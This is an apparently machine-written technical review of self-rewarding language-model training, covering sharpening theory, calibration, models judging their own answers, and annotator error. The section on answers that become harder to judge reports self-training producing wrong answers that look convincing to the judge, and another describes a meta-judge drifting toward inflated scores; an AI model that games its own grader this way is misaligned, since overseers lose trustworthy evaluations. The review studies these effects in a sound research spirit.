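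The reinforcement-learning variant is closer to self-rewarding training. It takes two answers per prompt and uses a form of DPO that fits the difference between their scores instead of a label for the winner. Its guarantee requires the most likely answer to be at least $1+\gamma$ times as likely as the runner-up, and the number of samples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$. If the top two answers have probabilities of 40% and 35%, $\gamma$ is one seventh, and the guarantee requires 49 times as many samples as when the top answer is twice as likely as the runner-up. The supervised variant avoids this problem because it picks the likelier answer however narrow the lead.

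Reinforcement learning with a bonus for exploring, however, can find answers that the starting model almost never writes. The number of samples it needs then depends on how complicated the family of possible models is, not on coverage. For one simple family, this reduces the number from exponential to manageable. Huang and colleagues call this example stylized, since anyone who could read such a model's parameters could sharpen it just by scaling them up. All of these guarantees also assume that training can reach the ideal sharpened model or an equivalent, which nobody can promise for a real network.

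*The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that learning to predict the next word tends to give a pretrained model good coverage as a by-product, and that coverage improves faster than the model's average prediction error. The paper uses "coverage" to mean the probability the model puts on high-quality answers, which is what matters in practice. This matches Huang and colleagues' coefficient only if the answers the model ranks highest are good.

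The answers a model considers more likely are often better. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, choosing the most likely of up to 50 sampled answers beat choosing one at random for every combination of model and task they tried. It also beat greedy decoding in many cases, but not all. Nearly every problem had at least one correct answer among its 50 samples. Guessing would do the same on the multiple-choice and true-or-false tasks, but some of the tasks were mathematics problems with numerical answers, which are harder to guess.

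They then trained models on the selected answers. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy rose by 19% on competition mathematics relative to its own greedy decoding, but by less than 2% on school arithmetic problems. These figures are for the best version saved during each run. If the team chose that version by its accuracy, the selection used a little outside information.

### Three answers over several rounds

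Huang and colleagues analyse training against a fixed starting model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends the theory to repeated rounds, in which each new model supplies the log-probabilities that score the next round's answers. With that score, the ideal update becomes

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} \;=\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25:

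| Round | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | 1 ÷ top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 1.37 |

A small lead grows into near certainty, but the order of the answers never changes. The human labels affect the result only through the starting probabilities. A smaller $\beta$ makes each update larger. At $\beta = 0.1$, one exact update raises each probability to the eleventh power and takes the first answer to 81%.

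The last column is the policy condition number for this one question. In general it is an average over prompts,

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the current model's own likeliest answer. This is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient, worked out afresh for each round's model. It falls towards 1 as the model becomes certain.

The minimum failure rate for a single round depends on the starting value, $\kappa_0$. A round "fails" on a prompt if the new model gives its own favourite answer no more than half of the probability. With $n$ training pairs and a set $\Pi$ of possible models, the share of prompts on which this happens is, in the worst case and leaving out minor factors, at least about

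$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

Long answers make this a serious obstacle. If the model assigns a probability of at most 90% to each word in its favourite answer, and that answer is 100 words long, the condition number is more than 37,000.

Repeated rounds are supposed to overcome the obstacle. After $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the model gives its favourite answer no more than $1-\delta$ of the probability is at most about

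$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\Big(c^{-1/2} + q^{\,T-1}\,\kappa_0^{1/2}\Big), \qquad q = \big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite answer and the runner-up, and $c$ is the lowest probability of the favourite answer on any prompt in any round. The starting model's condition number appears only in the second term, which each further round multiplies by $q$, a number below one. With 10,000 pairs a round, $c = 0.04$ and $\kappa_0 = 9$, $q$ is about 0.22, so the first term stays at 5 while the second falls from 3 after one round to 0.65 after two and 0.14 after three. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* concludes that iteration lets the model overcome a poor start.

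That conclusion is too strong, because $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of every favourite answer, including the starting model's. This means $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$, so the second term is never larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the bound. A starting model that is very unsure on even one prompt makes $c$ small and the first term large, and extra rounds don't shrink that term. The theorem does show that the rest of the bound's dependence on the starting model fades exponentially.

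### Confidence without correctness

Even a perfect version of the theorem would guarantee only that the model becomes confident and consistent. If the first of the three answers is the best, the chance of getting the best answer rises from 40% to 73% in three rounds. If the second is the best, that chance rises from 35% to 35.5% in the first round, then falls to 34%, 25% and 11% over the next three, so the process entrenches a mistake after briefly looking like an improvement. Both runs succeed equally well by the theorem's standard. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* acknowledges that the early rounds aren't meant to fit anyone's true preferences. It describes a later stage of efficient learning, but the bound for that stage also measures the model's confidence in its own favourite answer.

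He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, observed this on individual problems. They trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, rewarding it for answers to which it gave a high average log-probability. On 22 of the problems, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. On the other three, it changed two wrong answers to right ones and one right answer to a wrong one. They also prove that if the model is instead rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, and that majority stays the same during training, all the probability ends up on the answer that was most common at the start.

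*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested how much sharpening can gain without training the model. Its method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and uses the model's own probabilities to decide which version to keep. The target is the distribution that results from raising every answer's probability to the fourth power, the same as two rounds of squaring. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, solved 49.6% of a set of 500 competition problems with ordinary sampling and 74.8% with this method. Reinforcement learning with known correct answers reached 78.5%, so the pretrained model could achieve most of that improvement without further training. The method also raised the pretrained model's score on open-ended requests, as graded by GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 1.61% to 2.88%.

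Ordinary sampling solved as many problems as the new method did when given enough attempts at each one. We should expect this if sharpening makes good answers more frequent without creating new ones.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such samplers don't actually reach their target. They behave more like a search that keeps the likeliest candidates, and simpler selection methods recover much of the gain. So the team trained models directly towards the fourth-power distribution. The results depended heavily on the starting model:

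| Starting model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1% to 78.4% | 35.9% to 41.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 38.9% to 43.6% | 29.1% to 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | Collapsed into very short answers | Collapsed into very short answers |

The collapse happens because every extra word multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. If each word has a probability of 90%, a 20-word answer has a probability of 12%, and a 200-word answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. A model that has learned from demonstrations how long an answer should be has some protection against this, but a model that has only been pretrained has very little. Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy fall when selection favoured short answers that left out the reasoning.

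With milder sharpening, however, in which Talwar and colleagues raised the probabilities only to the power of 1.5, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved more of the mathematics problems than before when it had many attempts at each. Some correct lines of reasoning had apparently been too rare to turn up in the original samples.

### Why supporters still expect a gain

For this view to hold, the model's most common answer only has to be right more often than an answer drawn at random from the model, and there is good evidence that it is. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled many answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Among questions where 70% of a model's samples agreed, for example, the shared answer was right about 70% of the time.

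If many questions have the same 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 split, and each answer is right as often as its probability indicates, sampling gives the right answer 34.5% of the time ($0.40^2 + 0.35^2 + 0.25^2$). Always giving the most probable answer is right 40% of the time, and three rounds of squaring raise the model's accuracy to 38.5%. The model becomes more accurate overall even though it entrenches a mistake on 60% of these questions. Further rounds can't raise its accuracy above 40%, and by that point it is certain of all its answers, including the wrong ones.

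This reply is weaker when calibration breaks down, which Nakkiran and colleagues found happens after instruction training with reinforcement learning and when models reason step by step before answering. Self-rewarding training often involves one or both. Sharpening can still help if the model is somewhat miscalibrated, since the favoured answer only has to be better than the average sample, but the size of the gain is then hard to predict.

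The other difficulty is that log-probability scores a particular wording rather than its meaning, which is what calibration concerns. Suppose a model can reach the right answer through ten explanations, each with a probability of 5%, and a wrong answer through one explanation with a probability of 20%. The right answer has a total probability of 50%, but sharpening on log-probability would still converge on the wrong one. A majority vote over the final answers would avoid this, but it requires answers that can be matched and counted, which most essays and summaries don't have.

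There is also some evidence that sharpening helps on questions not used in training. He and colleagues trained their model separately on six problems where its highest-rated answer was usually wrong. Each time, the model went from wrong to right on two other problems. When they trained it on 32 problems where nearly all of its majority answers were wrong, its scores on two mathematics competitions still rose. Training can therefore entrench a mistake on one question without spreading it to others, although two test problems are very few to generalize from.

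The reply most relevant to self-rewarding training is that log-probability is a poor substitute for a judge's score. A judge like Yuan and colleagues', which assesses finished answers against criteria, can give a low score to an answer that the same model was likely to write. Huang and colleagues' definition of sharpening allows for such a judge, but their guarantees for particular methods don't cover it. In the three-answer example, suppose the judge scores the second answer one point above the others. With $\beta$ at 1, a single ideal update raises that answer from 35% to 59%, and the original favourite falls to 25%. Training on the judge's scores can therefore correct a mistake that squaring the probabilities would reinforce, but it can also displace a correct favourite if the judge is wrong.

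He and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Models that checked their own solutions in response to a written prompt improved much more than models rewarded for high average log-probability. Arithmetic is easy to check, which favours self-judging, but the results still depended on the prompt's wording. A small pretrained model could learn with only one of two versions of the checking prompt, while its instruction-trained counterpart learned with both and went from solving just over 60% of the puzzles to more than 80%.

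## The view that the model becomes a better judge as it trains

Sharpening depends on the judge the model starts with and can entrench that judge's mistakes. Supporters of the third view reply that the judge can change during training. In self-rewarding training, one model both generates and judges the answers, so training it to answer differently also changes its judging, and may improve it.

### The argument against a fixed judge

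The argument for this view starts with RLHF, where the generator improves during training but the frozen reward model keeps any blind spots it learned from its annotators. DPO has a similar weakness because it relies on a fixed set of human labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that superhuman models will need superhuman feedback, which neither method can provide.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues point out in *J-Zero* (2026) that a frozen judge also stops providing a training signal once the generator's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect.

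Yuan and colleagues propose treating judging as one more task for the language model. A judging prompt is an instruction, so a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at judging. The preference pairs contain no examples of judging, so any improvement would be a side effect of learning to answer. Such an improvement wouldn't violate the information limit, since the judge could be using previously unused knowledge from pretraining.

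Some evidence suggests that models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging answers to them. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), the correlation between models' accuracy at the two tasks is 0.80 for competition mathematics, 0.71 for multiple-choice knowledge questions and 0.90 for short programming tasks. But *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that general ability doesn't consistently predict how well a model judges the safety of answers, and that the ability to follow instructions doesn't predict it at all. A likely reason is that a model can check a mathematical answer against its own solution, whereas a safety verdict depends on a standard that somebody chose.

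Both comparisons are between different models. Larger models are better at most things, so a correlation across models doesn't show that teaching one model to answer better will make it judge better. Testing that requires following a single model through training.

### The experiment with Llama 2

Yuan and colleagues did this with Llama 2 70B, Meta's pretrained 70-billion-parameter model. Their human data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of prompts with answers that people had written and ranked. They took 3,200 demonstrations from it, using only the highest-ranked English answers to the first question in a conversation.

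The judging examples took more work, because people had ranked the answers without scoring them or giving reasons. The team had a model trained only on the demonstrations write a short justification and a score out of 5 for each answer. They kept a judgment only if the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking, and they discarded some of the examples scored 4 because the model gave that score most often. This left 1,630 examples, with reasoning written by the model and filtered using the human rankings.

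After learning from both sets, the model went through two rounds of self-rewarding training, which produced 3,964 preference pairs and then 6,942. Yuan and colleagues count the stage on human data as the first of three iterations and report results for each. They also tried training the model to imitate 11,254 answers it had given full marks, but this brought no improvement.

The answers got better by most measures. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The model won 9.94% of these comparisons after training on the human data, 15.38% after one round of self-rewarding training and 20.44% after two. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 70B, trained on more than a million human annotations, won 13.87%. The authors saw the same trend when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written each one. Average answer length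 more than doubled over the two rounds, which may explain part of the rise in win rate.

Mathematics and reasoning improved less. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, scores rose from 3.83 to 4.17 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and from 8.55 to 9.10 in the other categories. Accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mainly helped the model use its existing knowledge better, as the elicitation view would predict.

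Their more surprising result concerned judging. They tested the model on Open Assistant rankings that it hadn't trained on:

| Agreement with human rankings | Demonstrations only | With judging examples | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the same order | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Whole ranking identical | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% |
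| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 |

The last two rows measure how similar two rankings are, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. All five measures rose in the first round, although the model had seen no new examples of judging. In the second round, three rose again, one stayed the same and one fell.

### What the judging scores can show

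Most of the improvement in judging came from the human-filtered judging examples, which raised pairwise accuracy by 13.6 points. The two rounds of self-rewarding training added another 3.0. When Yuan and colleagues left the judging examples out, the model often ignored the scoring format or gave nearly everything a 4. The same number of prompts produced only 541 usable pairs in the first round and 429 in the second, and the resulting models performed far worse than those trained with the judging examples.

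The test was also small, with 541 examples, apparently one for each answer, and an average of 2.85 answers per prompt. That makes about 190 prompts and 500 pairs, so a gain of three points means roughly 15 more pairs ranked correctly.

A larger test of the same kind couldn't have shown that a judge was better than people, because it would count every disagreement with the human ranking as a mistake. Suppose the human ranking is right on 85% of pairs. A perfect judge would score only 85%. A judge that scored 81.7% could be right on anywhere from 67% of pairs, if it repeated every human mistake, to 97%, if it repeated none. A rise from 78.7% to 81.7% could come from better judgment or from copying more of the annotators' errors.

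A model's measured accuracy as a judge also depends on the scoring method. In *IPO*, Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an answer was suitable and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the answer's score. They compared this method with Yuan and colleagues' five-point prompt on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known labels. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct picked the better answer 77.7% of the time with the "Yes" method and 49.8% with the five-point prompt. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 78.1% and 17.4%. On the five-point scale, the models often gave both answers the same score and so picked neither. Garg and colleagues had also selected the best "Yes" prompt for each type of question, which presumably raised that method's accuracy.

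No training took place between those two measurements, yet the difference is far larger than any Yuan and colleagues saw from self-rewarding. The models could already tell many of the answers apart, but the scale was too coarse to show it. A judge can therefore seem to improve during training just because its scores become more finely graded. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often their judges gave ties, so it is hard to say whether this happened in their experiment.

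The loop also took signals from two outside models, though neither labelled any of the training pairs. The separate model that wrote the prompts was Llama 2-Chat 70B, which had learned from the million annotations. The team used Claude 2, another company's model, to help decide when to stop training. They saved a version of the model every 200 steps, and Claude 2 compared each version's answers to 253 prompts with those of the previous version.

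Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary and expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings. They hoped that a self-trained judge could surpass any judge trained on the original human data alone. The rise from 78.7% to 81.7% is some evidence for this, but they didn't train a separate reward model on the same rankings for comparison.

### Training the judge on its own judgments

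If a model's judging improves only as a side effect of training, it may soon fall behind the model's ability to respond. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) therefore trained judging directly in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* by giving the model a third role as a "meta-judge" that compares its own judgments.

Their model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, first learned from Yuan and colleagues' judging examples. In each round it wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times, with reasons. For each prompt, the team picked the answer whose scores varied most, because the model was least certain about it. The model then compared the judgments of that answer two at a time and decided which had applied the five criteria more accurately. The team presented each pair in both orders to reduce any preference for whichever came first. They used the results to calculate a rating for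 each judgment, much like a chess player's, and made a preference pair from the highest- and lowest-rated. They then used DPO to train the model on these pairs of judgments and the usual pairs of answers.

Over four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same precautions against long answers reached 35.5%.

The evidence on judging is weaker. The team measured agreement with GPT-4 in two ways. One test used 170 fixed pairs of answers on which GPT-4 had given the same verdict whichever answer came first. In the other, each judge picked the answers it rated best and worst out of seven, and GPT-4 checked that ranking.

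| Method and test | Before round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, fixed pairs | 51.5% | 56.5% | 52.7% | 55.7% | 53.0% |
| Meta-Rewarding, fixed pairs | 51.5% | 56.5% | 55.1% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Self-rewarding, judge's own pairs | 61.7% | 55.2% | 54.9% | 61.1% | 64.4% |
| Meta-Rewarding, judge's own pairs | 61.7% | 60.1% | 61.6% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

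On the fixed pairs, ordinary self-rewarding shows no upward trend, so the side effect that Yuan and colleagues reported didn't reappear in this smaller model. Meta-Rewarding did somewhat better, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct had scored 56.0% before any of this training, including training on the judging examples. Meta-Rewarding's net gain was therefore about 1.5 points, or two or three pairs out of 170, and with so few pairs, chance could produce differences of several points. On the judges' own pairs, which are closer to what training uses, the two methods ended with almost the same score. Training the judge directly seems to have produced the improvement sooner but not made it larger.

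The model's agreement with human rankings rose at first, then declined in later rounds. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's answers had by then become less similar to the human-written answers in the test.

The meta-judge also developed a bias toward high scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. It also began to give fractional scores such as 4.75, although its instructions called for whole numbers. The fractions helped separate similar answers, but scores so close to the maximum left little room to show improvement. The team trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds, and trained only its answering in the last two.

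### Making two internal judges agree

A model trained with DPO can be used to judge answers in two ways: by giving it a judging prompt, or by comparing the scores implied by its training. The DPO loss treats $\beta \log \rho(y)$, which measures how far training has raised an answer's probability, as that answer's score. Comparing the scores of two answers shows which one training has favoured.

*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two judges during ordinary self-rewarding training of Mistral-7B, a small pretrained model. The judges disagreed on 50% of new pairs after the first round and 52% after the third, about the rate expected if one of them had chosen at random. The prompted judge was right on only about half of the RewardBench pairs for which it gave a verdict.

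The team's remedy has two parts. The first trains the judges to agree. Let $P$ be the probability that the DPO-derived judge gives to one answer being better, and $Q$ the probability from the prompted judge. The extra loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{1}[P > \tau]\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \bar{P}) + H(Q)\Big) + \mathbb{1}[Q > \tau]\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, \bar{Q}) + H(P)\Big)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[P > \tau]$ equals 1 if the probability of that judge's more likely verdict exceeds the threshold $\tau$, which the team set at 0.7, and 0 otherwise. The bar marks a value that training holds fixed. The entropy $H$ is highest when a judge is undecided, so minimizing it pushes both judges away from 50%. In effect, the loss trains the less confident judge to match the more confident one. If $P$ is 0.9 and $Q$ is 0.6, for example, the loss pulls $Q$ towards 0.9 and leaves $P$ unchanged.

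The second part uses a pair for DPO only when both judges prefer the same answer. Their agreement is informative if their mistakes are independent, but it adds nothing if they make the same mistakes. Two independent judges that are each right 60% of the time agree on 52% of pairs, and they are right on 69% of those pairs ($0.36 / 0.52$).

Training the judges to agree makes them less independent, so the two parts partly work against each other. The combination still helped. Over three rounds, Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while with ordinary self-rewarding the rate went from 10.7% to 12.6% and back to 10.7%. With an outside reward model in place of the model's own judges, the rate reached 15.9%. When the team repeated the last round without one of the two parts, the rate was about 22.5%, whichever part was removed.

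With Mistral-7B-Instruct, judging accuracy also rose from round to round on the RewardBench pairs where both judges agreed, whereas it gradually fell under ordinary self-rewarding. Zhou, Guo and colleagues calculated each method's accuracy only on pairs for which it gave a clear verdict, so the methods weren't scored on exactly the same pairs.

### Labels that don't depend on the judge

Meta-Rewarding and consistency training both use the model's own judgments as labels, so a confident mistake can become a training target. Another approach is to construct pairs in which one answer should be better because of how it was produced.

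*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes an early method of this kind called Self-Taught Evaluators. It starts from human-written prompts and constructs a good answer and a worse one for each. The model then judges each pair and is trained only on the reasoning that led it to choose the good answer. According to the survey, many such methods still depend on human-written prompts, initial human-labelled data or a judging format that people designed.

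*SPARK* (2025) uses problems with checkable answers. It reuses the model's attempts, already marked right or wrong during ordinary training, to teach the same model to judge. The paper reports gains in both reasoning and judging. Batjargal (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tried the approach on programming with a 3-billion-parameter model. Results improved on the training problems but not on new ones. The model also moved about 34 times further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than one trained on test results alone.

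The clearest improvement in a judge comes from Chu and colleagues' *J-Zero*, which trains three models, a Challenger, a Solver and a Judge, without checkable answers. The Challenger writes tasks and is rewarded more when the Solver's answers score badly, while the Solver is trained to raise its scores. After each round, the Judge trains on equal numbers of two kinds of preference pair. In the first, the Solver's answer is ranked above the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has been trained to answer. In the second, the Challenger breaks a task into three to five parts, the Solver answers each, and the combined answer is ranked above the Solver's single attempt at the whole task.

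Chu and colleagues checked these labels with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that took no part in the training. In the first round, its verdicts matched about 54% of the labels overall, including 88% of the Solver-against-Challenger labels. They matched only 21% of the labels favouring combined answers, because the Solver couldn't yet handle the parts reliably. Agreement on the Solver-against-Challenger labels fell to about 66% once the tasks had become harder. Agreement on the labels favouring combined answers passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

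Over ten rounds, the Judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, still rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. Almost all of the gain came on hard pairs, in which the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. Polished style seems to have had less influence on the Judge's choices after training. When the team froze the Judge instead, the Solver improved about as quickly as it had with the trained Judge for three rounds, then levelled off.

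This is the best evidence so far that a judge can improve on its original training without new human labels. The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on a large set of preferences curated by people and AI systems together. *J-Zero* is therefore less independent of human data than its name suggests, though Skywork-Reward-V2 is also a demanding baseline to improve on. Because the Judge and the Solver are separate models, the experiment doesn't test whether judging and answering improve together in one model. The researchers also chose the rules for labelling pairs. In effect, they replaced thousands of human judgments about answers with two about methods, and one of those two was wrong for the first three rounds.

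The size of the benefit also depends on the generator. The average score on open-ended tasks rose by 11.2 points with Qwen3-4B-Base as Challenger and Solver, and by 0.4 points with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

### Better criteria

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, keep generation and judging closer together. A single model, Qwen3-8B, learns both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question, meaning a short list of criteria for grading the answers. A frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters then applies the rubric. A rubric $r$ for question $q$ earns the reward

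$$R = 0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F(r)$$

Here $J$ is the small model's score between 0 and 1, $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the better and worse answers, and $F(r)$ is 1 if the rubric follows the required format and 0 otherwise. A correctly formatted rubric that leads to scores of 0.9 and 0.4 earns 0.65. The rubric-writer does well when its criteria let a weak judge tell the two answers apart.

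One way to get the pairs is to treat the model's current answer as better than one it wrote between 20 and 100 training steps earlier. This needs no annotator, but it assumes that training improves the answers. If training only made them longer or more flattering, the rubrics would come to reward length or flattery.

Training improved the rubrics. On RewardBench 2, where most items ask for the best of four answers and guessing scores about 25%, accuracy rose from 26.2% with the untrained model's rubrics to 46.0% with the trained model's. When an 8-billion-parameter model applied the rubrics instead, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 62.4%. On health questions, agreement with rankings that GPT-4.1 had made using experts' rubrics rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. Rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote itself did worse, but 58.4% is still not far above chance.

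Training made the criteria more specific. The share that were bare labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that stated an expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For one geometry problem, the rubric put 80% of the weight on whether the answer gave a maximum area of 144, so the small judge only had to look for that number. Part of judging had become solving the problem in advance. This fits the idea that skill at judging and skill at solving are linked, at least where a problem has a definite answer.

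Li, Xin and colleagues also found that the judge with the best benchmark score didn't produce the best generator. A reward model from the same Skywork series as *J-Zero*'s Judge scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2, but a generator trained against a frozen copy of it averaged 59.7% across twelve other benchmarks, compared with 69.3% for the generator trained with the evolving rubrics. They attribute the difference to overoptimization, which Stiennon and colleagues saw when they trained too hard against a fixed reward model.

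### Answers that become harder to judge

A judge's accuracy also depends on the answers it judges, and training changes those. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts on answers to school arithmetic problems. The model had to answer without showing any working, which kept its accuracy at about 21%. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% of them were correct.

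This could happen without the judge getting worse. On a smaller sample, a frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after it, because training had selected for wrong answers that looked right. The difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers shrank from 31 percentage points to 6. A test on a fixed set of pairs, like those that Yuan and colleagues and most of their successors used, would not detect this decline.

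Zhou chose conditions in which the judge was likely to overstate the model's accuracy. The overstatement can be no larger than the share of answers that are wrong, so it is more limited when the model is usually right. When the model reasoned step by step and solved 84% of the problems, the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 percentage points after training. On a set of factual questions that the model mostly answered truthfully, the judge didn't overstate its accuracy at all.

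The model was also already capable of judging much more accurately. Even when prompted to work out the solution, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but it accepted about 1% when it had to commit to its own solution before using the answer it was given. When Zhou used this stricter judge for training, it continued to reject the wrong answers. The method needs a final answer to compare, which an essay or a piece of advice doesn't provide. *EvoLM*'s rubrics are a partial substitute there, because the model writes them from the question alone, before there is an answer that could influence them.

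## Whether the errors in human preferences average out

Some of the human labels a judge learns from are wrong. Whether the judge can become more accurate than the annotators depends first on whether their errors are random or shared. Random errors differ from annotator to annotator, as when one person misreads a sentence that the others read correctly. Shared errors are those most annotators make in the same direction, as when they all believe the same myth. A judge trained on many labels can average out random errors, but it learns shared errors as if they were correct.

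### Voting on preference pairs

Suppose five annotators label a pair independently, and each is right 70% of the time. The probability that at least three of them are right is

$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,0.7^{\,j}\,0.3^{\,5-j} \approx 0.84$$

With 25 annotators, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that annotators are right 77.5% of the time on four fifths of the pairs but only 40% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those pairs involve a common misconception. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority does much worse:

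| Annotators per pair | Majority accuracy, random errors only | Majority accuracy, some shared errors | The same, on the difficult fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% | 32% |
| 15 | 95% | 84% | 21% |
| 25 | 98% | 83% | 15% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 2% |

Beyond about 15 annotators, extra labels make the majority vote less accurate overall. The majority is already right on nearly all the ordinary pairs, and extra labels make it more likely to be wrong on the difficult ones. With unlimited labels, its accuracy settles at 80%. That is still higher than the average annotator's accuracy, so a model can outperform its annotators despite their shared errors, but those errors limit by how much.

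Developers rarely collect 25 labels for one pair. A model can get much the same benefit from single labels on many similar pairs, because its scores have to fit all of them at once. Given unlimited single labels, a Bradley–Terry reward model would score the better answer 1.24 points higher ($\log(0.775/0.225)$) on the ordinary pairs and 0.41 points lower on the difficult ones. Ranking answers by these scores would therefore get every ordinary pair right and every difficult pair wrong.

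This assumes that the model learns to treat the difficult pairs differently. If it instead learned from the ordinary pairs to prefer the accurate answer and applied that rule everywhere, it would also judge the difficult pairs correctly, despite their labels. The elicitation view relies on this possibility, which researchers have tested by training strong models on weak models' labels.

Checking whether annotators agree can leave many errors in the difficult pairs. In this example, if a developer keeps only the pairs on which all five annotators agree, 93% of the remaining labels are right, but 88% of the remaining difficult pairs have the wrong label. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if working conditions affect all the annotators on a project in the same way, the resulting bias may be correlated across them, and quality control based on agreement won't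 remove it.

### Models that outperform the experts they imitate

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the argument about random errors a formal version. They consider $k$ experts who answer questions, and a model that learns to imitate all of them. Let $f_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that expert $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the quality of that answer. The model $\hat f$ "transcends" its experts if its average quality is higher than that of the best one:

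$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i), \qquad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim f(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

A model that only imitates experts can't outperform the best of them if every expert is equally likely to answer any given question. A perfect imitator gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities, so its quality is the average of theirs.

The difference comes from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. In its usual form, a temperature of $\tau$ raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results. A temperature of one half therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, as in one round of the sharpening described earlier. At a temperature near zero, the model always gives its most probable answer.

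The simplest case has a single expert who knows the right answer but picks at random a fraction $\rho$ of the time:

$$f_\rho(y \mid x) = (1-\rho)\,f^*(y \mid x) + \frac{\rho}{|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Here $f^*$ always answers correctly and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers. With ten possible answers and $\rho = 0.5$, the expert is right 55% of the time and gives each wrong answer 5% of the time. A model that imitates the expert exactly has the same accuracy at a temperature of 1. Its accuracy rises to 93% at a temperature of 0.5 and approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

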